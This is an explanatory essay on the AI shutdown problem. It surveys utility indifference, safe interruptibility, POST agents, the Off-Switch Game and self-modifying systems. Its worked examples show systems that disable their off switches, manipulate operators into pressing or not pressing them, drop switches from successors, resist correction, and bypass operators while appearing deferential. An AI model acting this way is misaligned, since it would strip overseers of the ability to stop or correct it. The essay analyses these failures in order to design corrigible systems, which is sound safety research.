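Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to a shutdown button. In their model the system acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal running, *U*ₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*ₛ. If nobody presses, it scores *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it scores *U*ₛ + *f*, where

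*f* = (expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses) − (expected *U*ₛ if somebody presses).

The chess robot, with an even chance of a shutdown before it finished a tournament worth 10, did better to disable its switch (9) than to leave it alone (5). Being off is worth 0 to it, so *f* is 10 − 0 = 10. With the correction, leaving the switch alone is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10.

Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. It would leave it alone even if disabling it lowered the robot's score by only a millionth of a point, because the robot has nothing to gain. Once somebody has pressed the button, the robot can no longer change *f*, so it can raise its score only by doing well on *U*ₛ, which means shutting down.

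The correction has to depend on what the system does. If designers set the value of stopping once, at the start, a system that was initially indifferent and then won the lottery would have more to lose from being stopped, and so a reason to resist. It would have a reason to get itself switched off if its prospects got worse. Tyler's informal proposal of equal values needs the same continual adjustment.

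### What an indifferent system leaves out

Because the two branches are always worth the same, the system can value any plan by looking only at the branch in which nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it therefore plans exactly as if the button will never be pressed. A depot system with a 90% chance of being stopped at noon would still send its vans on all-day trips and make no arrangements for drivers stranded halfway.

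An indifferent system would also give up nothing to repair a broken switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a website that explains AI alignment, lists as one requirement that the system should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. The indifference correction doesn't give the system this motive, so the system can also create successors and subagents that lack the switch.

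A stranger problem arises when pressing the button is connected to how well things are going. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the system a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the system just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin had landed heads, so the "no press" branch would be worth 10. The correction makes the "press" branch worth 10 as well, so the system builds the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

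People pressing the button can have the same effect as the arm. Suppose the depot system can choose a safe plan worth 10, or a risky one that has an 80% chance of being worth 12 and a 20% chance of starting a fire, worth −100. The risky plan is really worth

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 100 = −10.4.

If the staff would press the button when there is a fire, and only then, no branch without a press contains a fire. The indifferent system therefore values the risky plan at 12 and chooses it, ignoring the kind of accident people installed the button for.

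The incentive can also lead the system to manipulate its operators. A system that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever its prospects turn out worse than it expected, so that people press the button. If its operators tend to stop it when its prospects turn out much better than it expected, it has a reason to change that tendency.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix these problems. Armstrong's original version already helps somewhat. He wanted *X* to be something like a quantum measurement, mainly so that its probability would stay constant. Suppose the button works through a quantum device that fails at random once in a million presses, and the correction applies to whether the device works. The system then plans for the rare world in which the device fails, and the fire counts in that world too.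 Building the arm gains the system nothing, because the coin still lands tails there and the press does nothing.

But the system now plans for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. It would bet all the depot's vans on the device failing, because the correction compensates it in the worlds where it loses. Soares and colleagues similarly object that a later version of Armstrong's method leads systems to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

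### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Many systems learn from rewards instead of starting with a written utility function, and they can learn to avoid being switched off without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. People interrupted it only to keep it dry, but in doing so they taught it to avoid the place where they interrupt it.

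Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

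This example sets γ, the weight on later rewards, to 1 and gives no reward for going outside itself. The best action outside is carrying a box, so Q-learning values going out at 1 and the robot goes. Sarsa counts the action the robot actually takes, which half the time is a forced halt worth 0, so it values going out at 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the update uses an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one people forced on it.

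A system is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once. It also describes how safe interruptibility prevents people from distorting what a system learns by interrupting it in bad faith.

The proofs require the system to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the switch unreliable at first and more reliable over time. On one of their schedules, the switch can still fail once in a hundred presses after the system has been in the same situation 10,000 times. This is a drawback if people most need to stop the early versions.

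Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised learner can be modified to be safely interruptible. This learner could not run on any real computer, but it would learn to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system must resist being shut off. The proof shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but it assumes that the designers have already given the system the correct reward function. The case for a lasting switch starts from the likelihood that the designers haven't.

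Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and need not estimate the value of each action. This gap matters more now than in 2016, because companies often use such methods to train language models. Planned stops are another gap. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to finish what it is doing first, but a robot that expects no interruptions won't plan for the stop. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

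### Thornley's theorem

These methods all aim for a system that has no reason to interfere with its switch in either direction. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed how hard that is to hit. In his first theorem, a system can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. As Thorstad sets out the conditions, Thornley assumes that:

- the system's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
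- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it prefers a higher chance of getting something it prefers;
- replacing one part of a gamble with another that it likes equally makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards;
- it does not care whether it tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

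Under these conditions, a system will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterward. Only a system with no preference between the two outcomes lacks this reason to interfere.

Most of the theorem's conditions look harmless, but Thorstad rejects the last one for systems that respect people's wishes. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an aversion to tampering by hand. Thorstad answers that designers need to train that aversion only if the system is otherwise willing to ignore people, and the theorem doesn't show that it is. The theorem is probably best understood as a list of places where a designer could intervene, including the condition Thorstad rejects.

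Thornley's other results concern how much a system would give up to interfere with the switch. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem* describes a trade-off between how easily a system can be shut off and its patience, meaning how much weight it gives to the future. Suppose a day's work is worth 1. If each day counts half as much as the day before, all work from now on is worth 2. If each day counts 99% as much, it is worth 100. The second system would give up far more to keep running, and it is also the one people would want for a long project.

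### Runs of different lengths

Thornley tries to solve the problem using the difference between having no preference and being exactly indifferent. Someone who can't choose between jobs in two cities usually still can't choose when one employer adds £10 a month. If they had valued the jobs exactly equally, the extra £10 would have decided it. A lack of preference can therefore survive small changes to either option that would upset exact indifference.

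In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training systems to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a run of the system from start to shutdown. A POST system can prefer a good five-day run to a bad five-day run, but has no preference between a five-day run and a one-day run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such a system ignores how its actions affect the probability of each run length.

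Suppose the depot system delivers 100 parcels if it runs for one day and 500 if it runs for five, and each length is equally likely. It could disable its switch, which would mean delivering 5 fewer parcels on the first day but would raise the chance of a five-day run to 90%. The two kinds of system compare these options differently.

| | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels in a one-day run | 100 | 95 |
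| Parcels in a five-day run | 500 | 495 |
| Average, weighted by the chance of each length | 300 | 455 |

An ordinary system uses the bottom row and disables the switch. A POST system compares runs of the same length, finds that disabling the switch is worse at both lengths, and leaves the switch alone. It also avoids one fault of the indifferent system, because it cares how a one-day run goes and so has a reason to prepare for one.

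To train this, Thornley and four colleagues developed a reward scheme, published in 2025, and tested it in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The scheme gives a smaller reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length. If each repeat cut the reward by a tenth, for example, an agent that always chose the long game would receive 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 for the same coins, so it would do better to mix the lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more general reinforcement-learning agents and to language models.

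Cullen and colleagues score the agents on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every available length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. According to Thorstad, agents trained this way came close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds.

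The gridworld result shows that training can produce this pattern of choices, but not that a capable system with the same pattern would leave a real switch alone. A gridworld agent has no operators to deceive, and its button is just another square. Thornley's proof is meant to show that a system with the right preferences would leave the switch alone, but it applies only if the trained system has the preferences its choices suggest.

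### What the remedy costs

Thorstad objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares a POST system to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A POST system likewise does its best for each possible length of its run and ignores any chance to make the run longer.

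The loss can be large. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 2, an agent that always chooses the long game collects 2, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offers 1,000 coins, the neutral agent still chooses it only half the time and averages about 500. Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know this and regard the expected number of coins as closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful".

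He is right about the drawback, and it isn't limited to coins. A POST system doesn't distinguish between a run ended by an operator pressing a button and one ended by a flat battery, so the disposition that stops it from resisting its operators might also stop it from recharging itself. Designers could fix some of this by making recharging part of the job, since the system can still prefer, among runs of the same length, those in which it kept its battery full. But they would have to think of every such task, and each one they added could give the system a reason to keep things running that people wanted to stop.

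Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely the system is to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the case for widespread resistance is weak, so for him the tax is too high. A seed AI may gain more from resisting as it improves, so a company might reasonably accept a higher tax. But the company would also give up more, because a more capable system could do more with a longer run.

### A robot that waits for an answer

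The remaining approach is to let the system care about the outcome but try to make the switch useful to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

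Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the person always knows which it is, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch in working order. It waits because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

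This quantifies Thorstad's remark that an order to stop is evidence. It also avoids the main fault of indifference, since the robot considers the possibility of being stopped and counts it as an advantage.

People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, she blocks a good plan with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

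which beats 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

They also used a more realistic model, in which people err less often when more is at stake. A person might easily allow a slightly bad plan but would hardly ever allow a terrible one. This assumption is reasonable when she can see how bad the plan is, but less so when the system is much more capable than she is, because the worst outcome may be the hardest for her to recognise.

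Too much uncertainty can make a system less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who makes a robot more willing to wait by having it treat information about its customer as less reliable than it really is. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Further uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This could be a serious problem for a system whose usefulness depends on handling many options.

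### When the system has little left to learn

The limit of 0.4 comes from the robot's 40% doubt about its plan. When the stakes are equal, a robot that would otherwise act waits only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the limit on her error rate falls to 0.01. Someone who is right 95% of the time could stop the robot when it is 60% sure, but not when it is 99% sure.

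Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that keeps updating its beliefs about what people want will eventually have learned most of what they can tell it, and after that it learns little from a press of the switch. It may still be uncertain, but if it doesn't expect the person's answer to reduce that uncertainty, it does better to act on its current estimate. The problem is worst for a seed AI, which should get better at learning with each version while its operators remain about as fallible as before.

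The system also need not wait for people to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. In the earlier 60% case, if the person errs a fifth of the time, waiting is worth 4. Disabling the switch and finding out the truth from old records would be worth 5 if doing so reduced the payoff by 1 in total.

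A larger possible loss can delay the problem. If the 99%-sure robot would lose 500 instead of 10 if it were wrong, acting has an expected value of 4.9, and the robot waits as long as the person's error rate is below about 0.34. A system that gives weight to unlikely disasters will therefore defer to fallible people for longer, but the error rate it will tolerate still falls as its confidence rises.

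This behavior can be defended in a system whose values and reasoning are sound. If the system is 99% sure and its confidence is justified, people who are wrong 5% of the time do better on average by letting it act. But people want a switch mainly for systems that have gone wrong in ways the systems themselves can't detect, and such a system can be very confident.

Soares and colleagues gave an example before the game was published. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and to learn what satisfies them. They assume they can correct it by saying they are unhappy. The AI studies whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, starts drugging people, and resists when the programmers try to turn it off. The AI is uncertain and learns from people, but the programmers chose the wrong thing for it to learn, and it isn't uncertain about that choice.

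The philosopher Sven Neth made a related objection in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), which Thorstad cites as pushback against this approach. Neth argued that an AI might not value learning in the way the game assumes, and that even if it does, it might not learn what people prefer. The person's answer would be worth nothing to a robot that doesn't value learning this way, and a robot that does could wait for the answer and still misread it.

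### What each side can see

Even a perfectly rational person can't judge a plan well without the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an AI that each have information the other lacks. In this game, giving either side more information can make the AI wait more often or less often.

Better information can make an AI more willing to wait, but it can also, more surprisingly, make it less willing. Suppose half of the depot system's proposals are for a new mountain route, worth 10 if the road is clear and −10 if it is icy, with both equally likely. The other half are routine trips, worth 5 whatever the weather. The operator can't tell which kind of proposal she is looking at, and she can't see the road.

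1. With nothing to go on, she approves everything, because the average proposal is worth 2.5. The system loses nothing by asking, so it can always ask.
2. Then the depot installs a camera that shows her the road. When it is icy, the average proposal is worth −2.5, so she starts refusing everything on icy days.
3. The system still gains by asking about the mountain route, since she now stops the dangerous trips. But asking about routine trips has become a bad idea, because she refuses half of them. The system sends those vans without asking.

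The average value of a proposal doubles from 2.5 to 5, but the system bypasses its operator half the time, so results can improve while deference falls. A designer who measured safety by how often the system asked would conclude that the camera had made things worse, while one who looked only at parcels might not notice that the system had learned to bypass people. The problem would disappear if the system could explain which kind of trip it was proposing and the operator could trust the explanation, but that trust would be harder to justify with a more capable system.

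Designers could try to combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know. The AI can block its shutdown, cause it or defer to the person. The proposed solution uses uncertainty like that in the Off-Switch Game, gaps in preference like those in POST, and utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another.

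If designers ranked obedience to the switch above every other value, the system's growing confidence in its plan could no longer outweigh it. But the system would also put that obedience ahead of its work. Soares and colleagues warned that a system required to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

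## Whether the switch survives when the system rewrites itself

In an online discussion of the Singularity Institute's claims, one contributor suggested building a machine that maximises something only until a set time or until somebody presses its stop button. Another replied that such safety features were fine for a normal program, whose failures would probably be local. This second contributor argued that an AI that would modify its own code through many versions was different, and that nobody should start one without a mathematical proof that it was Friendly.

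The first contributor wanted the machine's goal to include allowing shutdown, in addition to having an off switch in its wiring. A system that rewrites itself can quickly replace its wiring, so the switch will survive only if the system keeps that goal.

### A goal that protects itself

There is a good argument that the goal would last. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that a system will usually try to keep its utility function unchanged, because it evaluates every proposed change using its current function. This tendency is called goal preservation. His example is an agent that loves books. If it adopted the goal of burning them, its future self would work against what it wants now, so it has a strong reason to refuse the change.

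Suppose the parcel depot's system considers a successor that counts letters instead of parcels. The successor would deliver thousands of letters a day but only 20 parcels. The present version, which counts parcels and delivers 90 a day, scores the change at 20 and rejects it.

By the same reasoning, a system would keep its switch through a rewrite if its utility function already valued stopping when ordered, because a successor that ignored the order would score badly. According to Arbital's entry on utility indifference, an AI that wanted to suspend itself on command would even write the code for doing so if it found none. But if the function counts only parcels, goal preservation would lead the system to resist operators who later tried to add a switch, just as the book lover resists the arsonist. Designers therefore have to include the switch in the system's goals before the system can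 defend those goals.

Omohundro allowed for a few odd exceptions, including one he credited to Shulman. A system in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its own utility function and letting its opponent see it, because this makes its threat to retaliate credible. A system that expected people to switch it off could in principle make this change to deter them, and so serve its original goals.

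Forbidding the system to modify itself would not avoid these problems because, like the chess robot, it would look for a way around the ban. Omohundro thought that even if designers made the system feel something like nausea at the thought of editing its code, it could write a second layer of software on top of the first and make its changes there. The ban rules out only one method of improvement, and the system's goal still gives it a reason to use any other. Even with its code fixed, the system could change a lot else, such as its stored data and rules of thumb.

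### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Omohundro's argument assumes that the system foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its current goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when either assumption fails. They considered systems that can change their utility function or their policy (the rule they use to choose actions), and assumed that such a system can make any change at any time.

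One example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its designers expect it to earn the reward by winning. It then discovers that, because of a bug, a certain line of text will replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens.

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a perfect score at every step is worth 10 in total. Playing honestly scores 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. If the AI uses the bug, it will stop caring about chess and score perhaps 0.05 a step, or 0.5 in total. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the total value of future steps.

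| | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges later events by | The function it will have then | Its present function | Its present function |
| Allows for changes in its own later behaviour | Makes no difference | No | Yes |
| Value of honest chess | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Value of using the bug | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Main danger | May care only about surviving | May damage itself by accident | Resists correction |

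The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting its new score, which would make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down. They did not work out which would happen. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing as it does now, so it is indifferent between using the bug and leaving it alone, and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone.

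A realistic agent that starts with the best policy will provably only change into versions that also act optimally by its first utility function. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty would also discourage harmless changes such as faster code. The result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

Whether dropping the switch counts as "harmless" depends on the agent's first function. If that function assigns value to obeying a stop order, the theorem formalizes the good news from Omohundro. If it doesn't cover the switch, dropping the switch is harmless by the theorem's standard. A switch that neither helps nor hinders the agent creates a tie, so the agent may keep it or drop it.

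Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. This is a problem for the robot in the Off-Switch Game, which was willing to wait because it still had something to learn. Designers can avoid the problem by writing the learning into a fixed function from the start, such as "do what these people turn out to want." The system's beliefs about what those people want can then change without the function changing.

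The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. Real programmers seldom know that about their own code.

### How an indifferent system drops the switch

The indifference correction, which gives stopping and continuing equal value, makes a system plan as if nobody will ever use its off switch. Suppose such a system is choosing between two successors, one with an off switch and one without. Checking the switch takes a little computing time, so the system values the first successor at 9.9 and the second at 10, and it builds the second.

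One might expect the designers to prevent this by giving a low score to any shutdown that leaves a successor running. Say that a complete shutdown scores 10 and an incomplete one scores 0. The correction undoes it:

| | Successor with a switch | Successor without |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Somebody presses it, before correction | 10 | 0 |
| Correction | −0.1 | +10 |
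| Somebody presses it, after correction | 9.9 | 10 |

The system loses 10 points because its successor won't stop, and the correction restores all 10. It would fully offset any other penalty too.

Simple indifference therefore fails the requirement that Soares and colleagues set for successors and subagents, and the failure is worse for a seed AI than for a system that doesn't modify itself. A machine that is indifferent to its switch has no reason to remove it unless doing so brings some gain, but a seed AI searches its own design for small gains and so is more likely to find one in removing the switch.

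Without the correction, the same system has a reason to keep the switch. If the chance of a press is 5%, a successor with the switch is worth

0.95 × 9.9 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.905,

and one without it is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. But unless the designers have set the value of stopping exactly right, the system now also has a reason to prevent the press or to cause it, which is the fault that the correction was meant to remove. A later variant of the correction, called causal indifference, aims for a system that doesn't try to influence the order but does prepare for it. It would still need a definition of shutting down that covered successors.

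Whether the uncorrected system keeps the switch also depends on how likely it thinks someone is to press it. If that probability falls below about 1%, the 0.1 saved whenever nobody presses the switch outweighs the benefit of keeping it, and the system removes it. Omohundro described a similar exception to goal preservation, in which a system may delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to need if the function takes a lot of space to store. He thought this unlikely to matter much, but a shutdown clause is a likely candidate for deletion because people rarely press the switch on a system that works well.

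A system might also preserve the switch to reassure the people inspecting it. Soares and colleagues point out that a system might take extra care to make a new subagent obey shutdown orders, and that this could convince its programmers that the system itself is safe. They give this as an example of a non-manipulative way to make the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. But a system that preserved the switch only for its reputation would stop doing so when nobody was checking.

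### Losing it by accident

A system may want to keep its switch and lose it anyway. Suppose each rewrite preserves the switch with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, the chance of losing it in any one rewrite has to be about 1 in 100,000.

Testing could establish a figure like that, but slowly. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, by the usual rule of thumb. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials, each a complete rewrite followed by a stop order. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expect testing to take up most of the time that self-improvement needs. The number of internal states grows exponentially with the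 number of variables, so 20 on-off settings have about a million combinations and 40 have about a trillion. A more complex AI must therefore do far more testing for hidden faults, or it will collect more bugs at each stage and become unreliable.

They illustrate this with computer chess, where they say it takes more than 10,000 games, or around a day on a home computer, to confirm that a new version of a program is 1% better than the old one. That estimate is optimistic. Their example result, 5,050 wins to 4,950, would occur by chance about one time in six between equal programs (ignoring draws), and a convincing test would need more like 40,000 games. A fault in the switch should be easier to see than a 1% improvement at chess, because either the system stops or it doesn't. But a fault that appears only during some rare combination of tasks is as hard to find as any other rare fault.

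The figure of 0.37 assumes that nothing restores a lost switch. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to regenerate a useful function that somebody had deleted, as soon as it noticed the function was missing. If each later rewrite has an even chance of restoring a lost switch, and the rate of loss stays the same, the switch is missing only about 0.2% of the time, however many rewrites there are.

That is a very large improvement, but only if the damage is confined to the switch. If a faulty rewrite removes the stop routine, the system's utility function still values having one, so the system writes it again. If the rewrite removes the part of the utility function that gives the stop routine its value, the system doesn't detect that anything is missing, and goal preservation then protects the damaged goal. So the designers should worry much less about the code that carries out a shutdown than about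 the much smaller part of the utility function that gives the stop routine its value.

The assumption that mistakes in different rewrites are independent is also doubtful. A careful system will learn from its first near miss and make fewer mistakes, but one change to the routine that checks rewrites could spoil every later check.

### Asking for a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proof instead of testing to decide whether to rewrite its code. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, surroundings, utility function and code. Part of it searches for proofs while it works. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

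This proof requirement guards against accidental loss of the switch, as far as the axioms are true. It does not protect a switch that the utility function leaves out. Under the indifferent system's utility function, a successor without a switch is worth 10 and one with a switch is worth 9.9, and a Gödel machine with that function could prove that the first is worth more.

The proof rule also has a difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted a system that could approve a successor much like itself, which could approve another, and so on, as identical tiles cover a floor. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Here *T* stands for the system's axioms and rules of inference.

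1. The first version takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The successor will be cleverer, so the first version can't list its actions in advance and check them one at a time.
3. The first version can prove that the successor will do something only if *T* proves that it is safe.
4. To conclude that whatever the successor does *is* safe, it needs one more step: if *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
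5. Löb's theorem says that *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that *T* can already prove outright.
6. So the first version can take the missing step only for actions whose safety it has already proved, and those are the actions for which it didn't need to trust the successor.

By Löb's theorem, adding the missing step to *T* as an axiom would let *T* prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs could not be trusted.

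The obstacle applies to approval in advance. If the successor sends back each of its proofs, the first version can check them in the ordinary way and doesn't need step 4. But then the better designer has to wait for the worse one, which defeats much of the purpose of self-improvement.

A partial solution is to use a sequence of theories. Theory 1 is *T* plus an axiom that *T* proves only truths, theory 2 is theory 1 plus the same axiom about theory 1, and so on. A first version that uses theory 100 can approve a successor that uses theory 99. Each generation can prove a little less than its parent, and the sequence runs out after 100 generations. The designers could start with theory 1,000,000, so running out is perhaps not the serious problem, but it is odd that a system meant to get better at everything would have to get steadily weaker at mathematics.

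Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the descent. One puts a whole number into the theory without specifying its value. Each version can trust its successor's conclusions for a number one smaller than its own, and because the value is unspecified, every version can use the same theory. They thought this only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. They also sketched a very crude extension to systems that work with probabilities, but left open how such a system should decide whether to rewrite itself.

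I think this obstacle matters less for a switch than the mathematics suggests, because it concerns trust in a successor's reasoning in general, and a switch needs something narrower.

A designer may want to know only that a routine will halt every process within a second of the order, whatever those processes are computing. Engineers have proved claims of that kind about real software, including seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A successor could reason in any way, as long as it ran on top of a verified routine that it could not change. But then the system does not improve that routine, and the routine has to withstand a system that may have reasons to bypass it.

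### Programs that nobody can check

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), arguing that nobody could verify such a system at all. Their argument uses Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish.

1. Suppose that somebody has a checker that can examine any program and always say correctly whether it will harm people.
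2. Take any harmless program *P*, and write a new one that first runs *P* in isolation and then, if *P* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when *P* finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any such *P* finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

The same argument works with "ignores a stop order" in place of "harms people".

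The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, and designers can choose which program they build. A program that prints the date and ends clearly won't harm people, and the theorem doesn't rule out safety proofs for more useful programs. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it approves a program, and a seed AI could install only the rewrites that such a checker approves. The checker would reject some good rewrites. It could reject many, because a system that searches widely for improvements will probably find many that work for reasons nobody can prove, and it would reject more as the designs grew stranger.

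(Strictly, Turing's result applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all. But 300 bits of memory already have more states than the observable universe has atoms.)

In the discussion about the Singularity Institute, another contributor proposed using proofs in stages. People would build a first version that could not rewrite its own code, prove that it was safe, and start it. When they wanted a more powerful system, they would ask it to design a successor. They would check the design before turning the successor on.

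The main objection was that each version would be harder to understand than the last, until its proofs were too complicated for people to check. The proposer answered that the designer would have to supply the proof, that people would only have to check it, and that nobody would have reason to trust a design without a proof. This answer is strong because checking a formal proof is mechanical, and a program that does it can be short enough for people to inspect line by line, even if the proof runs to a billion lines.

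Checking that the theorem is the right one is much harder. "This program halts within a second of receiving the signal" is a precise statement about code, but it doesn't cover the traffic program on rented computers or the couriers still out delivering. A theorem that covered those would need a description of the world outside the computer, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description. The staged plan also assumes that the first version stays where it is while it designs the second, which a system with a strong enough goal might not do.

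### Safeguards meant to outlast the first version

In Yudkowsky's 2001 plan, the system itself agrees to a safeguard, and it must be able to work out the reasons for that safeguard again if it loses them. "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable," he wrote. He thought an early version could at first keep a switch just because its programmers said it was a good idea, as long as the AI later came to see the reasons for itself.

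Yudkowsky listed preserving the present goals among the tendencies that designers should avoid, because an AI that defended its goals could never correct a mistake in them. He wanted the AI to see its goals as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions, and to look for places where the chain had gone wrong. He called this causal validity. Someone who means to type "friendly" and finds a stray "q" in the word should delete the "q". Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat a bit flipped by radiation, a buggy line of code or a badly designed goal system in the same way, as an accident that made the result differ from what the programmers meant. If the programmers had a horrible sinking feeling about the whole design, the AI should take that as a sign of a deep error.

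For a switch, this would be better than goal preservation. A system that lost its goal of obeying stop orders through a faulty rewrite could trace where its goals came from and detect that something was missing. It would also accept a switch that its designers had forgotten to include. But it could do these things only if its ability to trace its goals survived the faulty rewrite and it understood the programmers' intentions correctly. Yudkowsky gave no mathematics for this, and he called his conclusions very tentative. He also admitted that the underlying rule, that an effect can't be more valid than its cause, has no obvious stopping point. If the AI followed the chain of causes back and found no valid cause at all, he hoped it would shut down in an orderly way because its programmers had prepared for that case.

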